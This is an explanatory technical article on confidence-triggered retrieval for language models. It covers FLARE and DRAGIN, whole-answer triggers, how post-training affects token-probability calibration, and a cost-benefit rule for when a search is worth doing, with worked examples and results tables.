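# Confidence-triggered retrieval and the calibration of base and chat-tuned language models

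## What do retrieval, token confidence and chat tuning mean?

Confidence-triggered retrieval is a way of deciding when a language model should look something up. A language model produces text one small piece at a time and attaches a probability to each piece. While those probabilities stay high, the model answers from what it learned in training. When they drop below a set threshold, the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds. This rule for when to search is called the retrieval trigger. FLARE, a 2023 method, checks the probabilities sentence by sentence.

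The method assumes that low probabilities indicate missing knowledge. But most people use models that, after learning to predict text, went through several more rounds of training to make their answers helpful. Accurate probabilities are at best a by-product of that training.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model stores facts in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. No facts are added after training ends, and coverage of obscure subjects is thin. The usual remedy is to retrieve relevant documents and give them to the model along with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and it is often shortened to RAG. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network converted each passage into a vector, a list of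 numbers, and another did the same for the question. The system then selected the passages whose vectors best matched the question's, and a generator with 400 million parameters used them to write the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system gave the exact reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion parameters and no documents.

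Many later systems fetch the few best-matching passages and paste them into the prompt of an off-the-shelf model, without training the retriever and generator jointly.

### What it costs to search every time

Searching a local index can be very quick. *RAGMark* (2026) measured under 35 milliseconds for embedding and retrieval together, and nearly all the waiting came from the model reading its longer prompt and writing the answer. Calls to outside services are slower, at 100 to 500 milliseconds each according to Zhang and Pei's *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). In the usual design, the model stops writing until the results arrive, and a long research task can make hundreds of these calls. Long documents also add delay. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a model took about nine seconds to read a full retrieved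 document before producing its first token, and using a summary instead roughly halved that time.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) estimated how many tokens models use per correct response. Averaged over nine models, the figure rose from 382 without search to 765 with it, partly because they counted each search call as 500 tokens. With search, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the rate at which models rightly declined questions with no answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

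Retrieval can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 thousands of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. GPT-3 answered each question once from memory and once with the best-matching Wikipedia paragraph.

| GPT-3's answer | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
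| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Never searching scores 34% here, and always searching scores 41%. A trigger that always picked the better option would score 51%, and that possible ten-point gain over always searching is the accuracy argument for using a trigger. Retrieval makes some correct answers wrong, mainly when the retrieved paragraph lacks the right answer. The paragraph contained the right answer in only 14% of those cases, compared with 88% of the cases where retrieval corrected a wrong answer.

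Models newer than GPT-3 are harder to mislead with irrelevant text, though to varying degrees. Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, gave six models multiple-choice questions about listed companies and added a paragraph about a different company. On founding years, GPT-5 lost at most 2% of the answers it had previously got right, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters lost between 33% and 79%, depending on the stock markets involved. When the target company's name was swapped into the wrong paragraph, GPT-5 lost 59% to 68%. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that draw on several documents. A random document lowered its score from 84 to 81, while a synthetic passage built to resemble the question lowered it to 33.

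Both experiments used distractors that the researchers chose, so they measure how much a bad passage hurts but give little evidence of how often a live search returns one. Ordinary Wikipedia retrieval did less harm. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026), searching for every question raised Qwen2.5-72B's average share of exact matches across five question sets from 31.9% to 38.8%. The share fell on only one set, WebQuestions, from 25.4% to 22.9%, and even there a looser score based on overlapping words rose slightly. Training can also reduce the harm. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), irrelevant documents cut a model's factual scores by 30–40%, and training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the loss to 10%.

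Retrieving for every question usually improves answers on average. But Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *BalanceRAG* that many answers score about the same with or without retrieval, so retrieving for those questions is wasteful. On a smaller number of questions, retrieval makes the answer worse.

### How a model arrives at a probability

The pieces a model writes are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. At every step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens of thousands of entries or more. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

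$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 2 they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and at temperature 0.5 they sharpen to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The order of the tokens and what the model has learned stay the same, but the top probability ranges from 0.51 to 0.87. A threshold such as 0.6 is therefore meaningful only when the temperature is fixed.

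For a whole answer, the natural quantity is the sequence likelihood, the product of its token probabilities. Products shrink with length. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12, although the model was equally sure at every step. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms of the token probabilities. The trigger of Chen and colleagues uses this average with its sign reversed, for an answer $a$ of $n$ tokens to a question $q$:

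$$u = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

A higher $u$ means a less confident answer.

The probability of the chosen token ignores how the rest of the probability is spread. Entropy takes that into account:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one token has probability 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the top probability is the same, but the entropy is about 3.8 bits because the remaining probability is spread over more tokens. Zhang and Pei define uncertainty as the moment when entropy crosses a threshold.

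Neither number directly measures ignorance. After the words "Marie Curie was born in", the continuations "Warsaw", "Poland" and "1867" are all correct, so a model that has the facts will divide its probability among them. Retrieved text also shifts the numbers. Lee and colleagues found that output entropy grew as they put more distracting text in the prompt.

### From base model to chat-tuned model

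A base model has only been through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token at each position in a very large body of text. Its penalty for each prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Over many examples, this penalty is smallest when the probabilities equal the true frequencies. If a phrase continues with "Paris" in 70% of cases, the ideal probability for "Paris" is 0.7. Pre-training therefore rewards predicting text well, which is related to but different from predicting what is true.

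Base models make poor assistants. A base model may well continue a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is everything developers do after pre-training to fix this, and it produces a chat-tuned model. Developers combine the following stages in different ways, and some models skip one or more.

Most chat-tuning recipes start with supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning. People, or another model, write example instructions with good responses, and the model learns to predict the responses. The penalty is the same as in pre-training, but the collection of text is much smaller and nearly all of it is in the voice of a competent assistant.

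In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark which of two responses they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences by giving each response a score. The chat model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Training usually includes a penalty that limits how far the chat model moves from its starting point.

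Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ a frozen copy of its starting point, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant that governs how far the model may drift. In words, the loss falls as the model raises the preferred response, relative to where it started, more than the rejected one. It acts directly on sequence likelihoods, the very quantity that some triggers read.

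Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards uses a program, instead of human preference, to judge a model's output. The model attempts a math or coding problem and is rewarded if its final answer matches the correct one or its code passes its tests. Developers rely heavily on this stage for models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

Training on preferences or test results rewards the response as a whole. In its basic form, it doesn't check whether the probability the model assigns to a response matches how often such responses are right.

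### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are correct. Checking this requires a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. The score can be a token probability, a sequence likelihood or a percentage that the model states in words, and a model may be well calibrated on one of these but poorly calibrated on another.

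No finite test has enough answers at exactly 0.83 to check that value, so researchers sort answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, use ten bins of equal width. Plotting the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence gives a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average distance between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

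$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

Discrimination, a separate property, is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an expected AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

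Ten answers are enough to see both at work.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. AUROC compares each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones, which makes 25 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 9 pairs (three right at 0.9 against three wrong at 0.6), ties in 12 and scores lower in 4. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.6, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

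Changing every 0.9 to 0.6 and every 0.6 to 0.4 makes confidence match accuracy in both groups, so ECE falls to zero. AUROC stays at 0.6 because the order of the answers doesn't change. Giving all ten answers a confidence of 0.5 also makes ECE zero, but AUROC drops to 0.5 because all the scores are the same. Scores can also rank answers perfectly but be badly calibrated. If the five right answers score 0.99 and the five wrong ones score 0.95, AUROC is 1, but ECE, with each score as its own group, is 0.48.

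A threshold of 0.97 would perfectly separate the right answers from the wrong ones in that last set, but a threshold of 0.8, which might suit another model, would trigger no searches and leave five wrong answers uncorrected.

Confidence-triggered retrieval is difficult to use with chat-tuned models because it compares the model's token confidence with a threshold, and post-training may have changed the confidence scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude from earlier work that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even where accuracy improves. A new threshold will correct the trigger if post-training has only changed the scale of the scores, but no threshold will correct it if their order has changed too.

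## How does a trigger based on token confidence work?

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces FLARE (forward-looking active retrieval), designed for long answers, where one search at the start often isn't enough. For a summary of Joe Biden's life, for example, a search for his name may turn up nothing about where he studied or when his presidential campaign began, and this gap only becomes apparent when the summary reaches those details. FLARE therefore decides at every sentence whether to search. Su, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call methods of this kind dynamic retrieval. A simpler kind of trigger decides only once, after the model has finished its answer.

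### FLARE, sentence by sentence

Before the model writes the first sentence, the system always searches with the user's question and adds the results to the model's prompt. For each later sentence, it follows the procedure below.

1. The model drafts the next sentence from the question and the answer so far, without any documents. In practice it writes 64 tokens, and the system keeps the first sentence and discards the rest.
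2. The system compares the probability of every token in the draft with a threshold θ.
3. If every token reaches θ, the draft goes into the answer unchanged.
4. If even one token falls short, the system builds a query from the draft, searches, puts the documents in front of the question and has the model write the sentence again.

Write $x$ for the question, $y_{<t}$ for the answer so far, $\hat{s}_t$ for the draft, $q_t$ for the query and $\mathcal{D}_{q_t}$ for the documents that the search returns. The sentence that enters the answer is then

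$$y_t=\begin{cases}\hat{s}_t & \text{if all tokens of }\hat{s}_t\text{ have probability}\ge\theta\\ \mathrm{LM}([\mathcal{D}_{q_t},x,y_{<t}]) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the threshold θ at 0, the system never searches, and at 1 it searches at every sentence. After a search, the system accepts the rewritten sentence even if its tokens also have low probabilities. At each new search, it removes the documents from earlier searches to keep the prompt within the model's input limit.

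Jiang and colleagues chose θ on development data, using 0.8 for three of their four tasks and 0.4 for the other. A threshold of 0.8 is strict for a single token. If two wordings are equally good, each gets a probability of at most 0.5, so the system searches even though the model might have stated the fact correctly without searching. Long sentences are also more likely to trigger a search because they have more tokens that could fall below θ. If each token independently had a 5% chance of falling below θ for a harmless reason, such as an equally good alternative wording, a 10-token sentence would trigger a needless search 40% of the time and a 30-token sentence 79% of the time.

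### Turning a doubtful sentence into a query

The draft is a good guide to what information is needed next, but it may contain the error that the search should fix. In the FLARE paper's example, the draft reads "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania". Biden attended the University of Delaware, so searching for the draft unchanged could bring back pages about the wrong university.

One remedy is to delete tokens whose probability is below a second threshold, β, from the query before searching. Jiang and colleagues set β at 0.4. If "Pennsylvania" has a probability of 0.3, which is below both θ and β, the system searches with the query "Joe Biden attended the University of". At 0.6, the token would still trigger a search, but the query would include the error. At 0.95, the system would not search, and the wrong university would go into the answer.

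The other remedy is to search with questions. The system picks out each span of text with probabilities below β and has a second model, gpt-3.5-turbo, write a question that the span would answer, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" If there are several spans, it searches once for each question and interleaves the results into one ranked list.

Masking helped a little on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that each combine two facts from Wikipedia. The share of exact matches was 48.8% with the full draft as the query, 51.0% with β at 0.4, and 50.6% with β at 0.6. Masked sentences and written questions did about equally well on the two datasets where the researchers compared them.

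### The premise and the papers behind it

The trigger helps only if the model's probabilities drop when it lacks knowledge. Jiang and colleagues assume that they do, writing that language models "tend to be well-calibrated" and that "low probability/confidence often indicates a lack of knowledge". The three papers they cite for this disagree with each other.

The oldest study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), has the same lead author as FLARE. It tested whether the language models T5, BART and GPT-2 had well-calibrated probabilities when answering questions, and the answer was "a relatively emphatic no". A 3-billion-parameter version of T5 with extra training on question answering got 43.7% of a hard multiple-choice set right, with an ECE of 0.222. Most of its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. When asked which process produces oxygen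 and sugar, it gave respiration a probability of 1.00 and photosynthesis, the correct answer, a probability of 0.00, both rounded to two decimals.

The same experiments showed that a correct answer can get a low probability because of its wording, which matters a good deal for a rule about single tokens. For one question about a person's character, the correct answer "devoted" got a probability of 0.04, while its near-synonym "dedicated" got 0.94. The researchers tried several fixes, some of which reduced the calibration error considerably, but FLARE uses the raw probabilities without any of them.

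*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is the strongest support for the premise. The team, at Anthropic, tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. This result depended on the format. The prompt listed lettered options and the model answered with a letter, so each possible answer was a single token. Kadavath and colleagues wrote that they would not expect calibrated answers without visible options, because the model would have to split its probability between phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing one option with "none of the above" also made calibration clearly worse. They wrote that they would eventually like to train models to express calibrated confidence in long free-form answers.

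FLARE has to work without lettered options. The words in its drafts are free text, where the paraphrase problem is at its worst.

The third citation, *Can Open-Domain QA Reader Utilize External Knowledge Efficiently like Humans?* (Varshney, Luo and Baral, 2022), found that a model's answers were more likely to be right when its confidence was higher. This is evidence about how confidence ranks answers, which is closer than calibration to what a trigger uses, because the threshold can be tuned afterwards. But the models were T5 variants that answered trivia-style questions in a few words, and the score covered a complete answer rather than individual tokens.

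In 2023 there was some support for the weaker half of the premise, that low probability often goes with missing knowledge, but these papers do not support the claim that language models are well calibrated in general. None of the results above concerns a single doubtful word in the middle of a paragraph, which is the case FLARE has to handle.

### What FLARE achieved

The original experiments tested text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 model, through OpenAI's API on at most 500 examples from each of four datasets. A typical 2WikiMultihopQA question is "Why did the founder of Versus die?" StrategyQA has yes/no questions that need both common sense and facts, such as "Would a pear sink in water?" ASQA has ambiguous questions whose answers should cover every reading, and WikiAsp requires summaries of a subject under given headings. Each prompt contained four to eight worked examples.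 For 2WikiMultihopQA and StrategyQA, the examples included reasoning in full sentences before the answer, so FLARE had sentences to check even when the final answer was one word.

The system searched Wikipedia with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, except for WikiAsp, where it used Bing. The scores below are percentages of exact matches, except for WikiAsp, which is scored on factual consistency.

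| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA | WikiAsp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 47.1 |
| One search, with the question | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 | 52.4 |
| Search every 16 tokens | 43.2 | 71.2 | 39.9 | 51.8 |
| Search every sentence, with the previous sentence | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 | 52.6 |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 53.4 |

FLARE scored highest on every dataset, but its margins varied widely. On 2WikiMultihopQA it beat a single search by 11.6 points, and it also beat the 47.8 scored by a method that used hand-written examples of how to split a question into parts. On ASQA and WikiAsp it led a single search by about one point. On StrategyQA, every fixed search schedule did worse than no search, and only FLARE did better. That test set had just 229 questions, so FLARE's 4.4-point lead over no search amounts to ten questions.

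The confidence trigger probably accounts for little of FLARE's twelve-point gain over the previous-sentence method on 2WikiMultihopQA. In a separate comparison, Jiang and colleagues searched at every sentence, without a threshold, and changed only the query. The score was 39.0 with the previous sentence as the query and 48.8 with a draft of the next sentence. Searching with a draft therefore accounts for nearly ten of the twelve points. The full system adds another 2.2 points, which may come from masking.

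The trigger saves searches on this dataset. The researchers moved θ from 0 to 1 and recorded the score and the trigger rate, here the share of sentences with a search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the score levelled off once the rate passed about 60%, so searching at the most confident sentences did not improve it. On StrategyQA, the score fell once the rate passed about 50% because the extra documents did harm, which fits the table. Rates between 40% and 80% usually worked well.

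These curves are consistent with the premise, but they don't isolate the effect of confidence. A stricter test, which the sweep doesn't include, would compare FLARE with a system that searches at a random 60% of sentences. If performance also levelled off at 60% with random searching, overlap between the retrieved documents would explain the plateau, and the model's confidence would have little to do with it.

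FLARE brought no significant gains on two further datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia and ELI5. Wizard of Wikipedia consists of dialogues whose replies have about 20 tokens, too short to need several pieces of information. ELI5 has open-ended questions that call for in-depth explanations, and a single search didn't significantly help with those either. Jiang and colleagues partly attribute the ELI5 results to the difficulty of scoring such answers.

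Counting searches also underestimates the computation FLARE needs. After each search, the model discards the sentence it has just written and generates a replacement. In a simple implementation, it must also process the new documents and reprocess the question and the answer so far.

### DRAGIN: doubt weighted by importance

FLARE treats all tokens alike. A shaky "the" sets off a search just as a shaky surname does. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, tried to fix this by asking of each token how uncertain the model was, how much the later text depends on it and whether it carries any meaning. The score is a product of three factors:

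$$S(t_i)=H_i\cdot a_{\max}(i)\cdot s_i$$

The first factor, $H_i$, is the entropy of the model's probabilities at position $i$. The second comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Each token distributes weights that add up to one over itself and the tokens before it. If $A_{j,i}$ is the weight that token $j$ gives to the earlier token $i$ in the model's last layer, then

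$$a_{\max}(i)=\max_{j>i}A_{j,i}$$

is the largest weight that any later token gives to token $i$. The third factor, $s_i$, is 0 for words on a standard list of function words, such as "the" and "of", and 1 for everything else. The system searches when the score of any token exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a token has an entropy of 2 and the threshold is 0.6. If some later token gives it a weight of 0.4, the score is 0.8 and the system searches. If no later token gives it more than 0.1, the score is at most 0.2 and the system keeps the text. If the token is "the", the score is 0 regardless. The score depends on later tokens, so the system can only score a token after the model has written at least one more.

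DRAGIN also uses attention to build the query. It finds the earlier tokens that received the most attention from the position that triggered the search, then joins the top few in their original order. Suppose the model has identified the director of the film Hypocrite and then writes "Miguel Morayta died on 19 June 2013", and the score at "19" is high enough to trigger a search. The tokens with the most weight might be "Miguel", "Morayta" and "died", which would make the query "Miguel Morayta died". These tokens can come from anywhere in the text, including the question, whereas FLARE builds its query from the current draft.

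The system then cuts the answer just before the doubtful token and adds the documents to the prompt, and the model continues from "Miguel Morayta died on". FLARE would have discarded the whole sentence instead.

In tests on chat-tuned Llama 2 and Vicuna models, DRAGIN usually scored higher than FLARE. It didn't seem very sensitive to its threshold. When Su and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 on HotpotQA, another set of questions that combine facts, the share of exact matches stayed between 29.3% and 30.4%.

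Unlike FLARE, which needs only token probabilities, DRAGIN needs access to the model's attention weights, which some commercial interfaces don't provide. Zhang and Pei also point out a weakness in its first factor, entropy, which can be high because the model lacks knowledge or just because several wordings would fit. This makes it hard to tell when a search would help. The list of function words removes some of the cases where only the wording is uncertain, but it wouldn't remove a choice between "devoted" and "dedicated".

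### Scoring the whole answer at once

The simpler kind of trigger has the model answer the question from memory, boils the token probabilities down to one number, and searches if that number is too low. The model then answers again with the documents. A common score is the sequence likelihood, normalized for length. For an answer $a$ with $n$ tokens to a question $q$, it is

$$c(a\mid q)=\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})\Bigr)^{1/n}=\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})\Bigr)$$

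and the system searches when $c<\tau$ for some threshold τ. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It equals $e^{-u}$, where $u$ is the average negative log probability in the trigger of *Decide Then Retrieve*, so a threshold on one is also a threshold on the other.

The root is meant to reduce the effect of length, which is the reason *LUMOS* (2026) gives for using the same formula. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses both this version and the plain product. Three invented answers show the advantages and disadvantages of the normalization.

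| Answer | Lowest token probability | Product | Normalized likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, one at 0.30 and the rest at 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 20 tokens, one at 0.30 and the rest at 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 40 tokens, all at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The plain product rates the 40-token answer below the 5-token one, although the longer answer has no doubtful token. Normalizing for length corrects this, but it also makes a single doubtful name count for less as the answer grows. The score of an answer with one such name rises from 0.75 at five tokens to 0.90 at twenty. With τ at 0.8, the system would retrieve for the five-token answer but not for the twenty-token one, while FLARE's rule would trigger retrieval for both at the same threshold. A whole-answer score therefore works best for short answers.

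The score $c$ is also not the chance that the answer is right. Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) used it in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* to choose between a model's own answer and a retrieved one, and they say that it doesn't estimate that chance. They converted it to a percentile rank among all the questions instead of applying a fixed cut-off to the raw value.

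Varshney and colleagues built an early system of this kind. A T5 model first answers without any passages. If its confidence is too low, a second model reads a few retrieved passages and answers, and in some versions it keeps reading more until it is confident enough. The first attempt takes about 6% of the computation needed to read five passages. On Natural Questions, the system matched the 43.3% accuracy of always reading five passages while using a little over half the computation. The researchers counted only the computation used for reading, not for searching.

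The researchers included the random baseline that FLARE's sweep lacks. For each way of choosing which questions get passages, they plotted accuracy against computation and took the area under the curve, where higher is better. Choosing at random scored 36.1, while choosing by the product of the token probabilities scored 41.1, by their average 41.0, and by the probability of the first token alone 40.8. Choosing by confidence was clearly better than choosing at random, and for answers of a few words it hardly mattered how the researchers summarized confidence.

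Later systems summarize token probabilities differently to suit the task. For multiple-choice questions, *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) describes a trigger that uses only the first token and subtracts the probability of the second-best option from that of the best. If the best option has a probability of 0.55 and the runner-up 0.40, the margin is 0.15. If the three other options have 0.15 each instead, the margin is 0.40. When the margin is below the threshold, the model answers again with the top five documents. *AB-RAG* (2026) bases its confidence score on three measures: the average token probability, how well the answer fits the evidence, and how cleanly the search separated relevant from irrelevant passages.

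*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) computed the entropy at every token of an answer and used either the mean or the maximum as the score. The maximum is similar to FLARE, since one uncertain token is enough to raise it. A small classifier trained on the scores decided when to search, instead of a threshold set by hand.

A whole-answer trigger searches at most once per question, while FLARE averaged between 1.4 and 4.1 searches in the same comparison, depending on the dataset. But a single number doesn't show which part of the answer is uncertain. For "Why did the founder of Versus die?", the useful second search is for Gianni Versace, whose name isn't in the question.

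## What must a confidence score get right for the trigger to work?

A low score is a good reason to search only if searching is likely to improve the answer. Whether to search depends on how likely the current answer is to be right, how often retrieved documents fix a wrong answer, how often they spoil a right one, and how much time and compute the search takes. Together these quantities give an exact rule for when to search.

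### When a search is worth its cost

Suppose the model's answer from memory is right with probability $p$. A search turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability $g$ and a right answer into a wrong one with probability $h$. It costs $c$, measured in right answers, so $c=0.1$ means that one extra right answer is worth ten searches. After a search, the answer is right with probability $p(1-h)+(1-p)g$. Subtracting $p$ and the cost gives the value of retrieval:

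$$V=(1-p)g-ph-c$$

This is positive, and the system should search, when

$$p<\frac{g-c}{g+h}$$

With the invented values $g=0.6$, $h=0.1$ and $c=0.1$, the cut-off is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. For an answer with a 0.5 probability of being right, a search is worth 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.15. If the confidence score for that answer is 0.75, the system skips the search and loses the 0.15. Skipping would be correct if the true probability were 0.75, because the search would then be worth −0.025.

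Searching isn't always worthwhile, even when $c=0$. The cut-off in this example is then 0.86, because above that point the documents spoil more answers than they fix. Retrieval had a much less favourable result in Mallen and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment, where the retrieved paragraph fixed 17 of every 66 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of every 34 right ones. That makes $g$ about 0.26 and $h$ about 0.29, so the cut-off is 0.47 with $c=0$ and 0.29 with $c=0.1$.

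The rule is a special case of a result about cascades, in which one model answers first and passes some questions to a second model that uses more compute. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved that the best policy passes a question on when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty for passing it on. In retrieval, the second model is the first model with documents in its prompt. They also showed that capping the share of questions passed on is equivalent to setting a suitable penalty, so the rule also covers a system that can search for only a fixed share of questions.

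### Ranking and calibration

This example uses the same values of $g$, $h$ and $c$. The model has a 90% chance of being right on the easy half of the questions and a 30% chance on the hard half, so a search is worth −0.13 on an easy question and 0.29 on a hard one. The table shows how the trigger would perform with different confidence scores.

| Score on easy and hard questions | Threshold | Questions searched | Average value per question |
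|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.71 | Hard half | 0.145 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.71 | All | 0.080 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.71 | None | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.97 | Hard half | 0.145 |

The constant score of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated but wastes searches on the easy questions, while the overconfident scores of 0.99 and 0.95 work as well as the true probabilities once the threshold is 0.97. Developers can find that threshold by running some questions with known answers both with and without search and keeping the value that works best. A threshold tuned this way only requires scores that rank the questions well. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, likewise note that a cascade can use uncalibrated confidence to decide which questions to pass on, but needs calibration to predict its error rates.

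Calibration matters when someone applies a threshold to a model or task it wasn't tuned for. In *Retrieval as a Decision*, Wang, Wei and Ling (2025) tested a trigger that scores the first 20 tokens of a draft answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, an entropy threshold of 0.80 triggered retrieval for 2.8% of questions with Qwen2.5-7B and 52.4% with Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Llama needed retrieval less, since it answered 80.8% of questions correctly without documents, compared with 60.8% for Qwen. The same entropy value can mean different things for two models because entropy isn't a probability of being right.

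Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold to meet a target trigger rate, for example by running a search for the 20% of sample questions on which the model is least confident. This adjusts for the scale of a new model's confidence scores and doesn't require known answers. But it also fixes the trigger rate in advance, whether the new model is wrong on 5% of the questions or 50%.

If the scores are calibrated, the cut-off can come directly from the formula. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a similar rule for tests. The model would be instructed to answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$. It would gain one point for a right answer, get none for "I don't know" and lose $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t=0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above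 90%. A model that is right on 60% of the answers it rates at 0.95 would lose an average of three points on each of them.

### What confidence leaves out

Two equally uncertain answers can call for different decisions, because the model's confidence in its answer doesn't indicate what the document collection contains. Suppose both answers have an even chance of being right, with $h$ and $c$ still at 0.1. A search is then worth 0.25 for a question the collection covers well ($g=0.8$) and −0.125 for one it barely covers ($g=0.05$).

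Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out when the first model's confidence is enough. Ranking questions by the chance that its answer is right must give the same order as ranking them by the difference between that chance and the second model's. The two orders always match when $g$ and $h$ are constant, because $V$ falls steadily as $p$ rises. They can differ when the second model is a specialist that does well only on some questions, and a document collection is often a specialist in this sense.

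There is evidence that $g$ and $h$ vary with the question. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024), a study of GPT-3.5 with four retrieval methods, found that retrieval helped on rare facts but lowered accuracy on popular questions. This partly favours confidence triggers, because models tend to be less sure of rare facts. But questions that are hard to answer from memory may also be hard for the retriever. Zellinger and Thomson point out a similar effect in cascades, where a large model makes more mistakes on the questions it receives than on questions in general, because the small model passes on the hard ones.

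Wang and colleagues use a weaker assumption, which they call usefulness calibration. It requires an uncertainty threshold above which searching helps on average, or at least does no harm, and below which it doesn't help on average. They checked this with two models on three datasets, using a score based on the gap between the two highest logits. The table gives the results for questions above the threshold, as shares of all questions.

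| Model and dataset | Fixed by retrieval | Spoiled by retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 2.6% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 9.8% | 20.0% |

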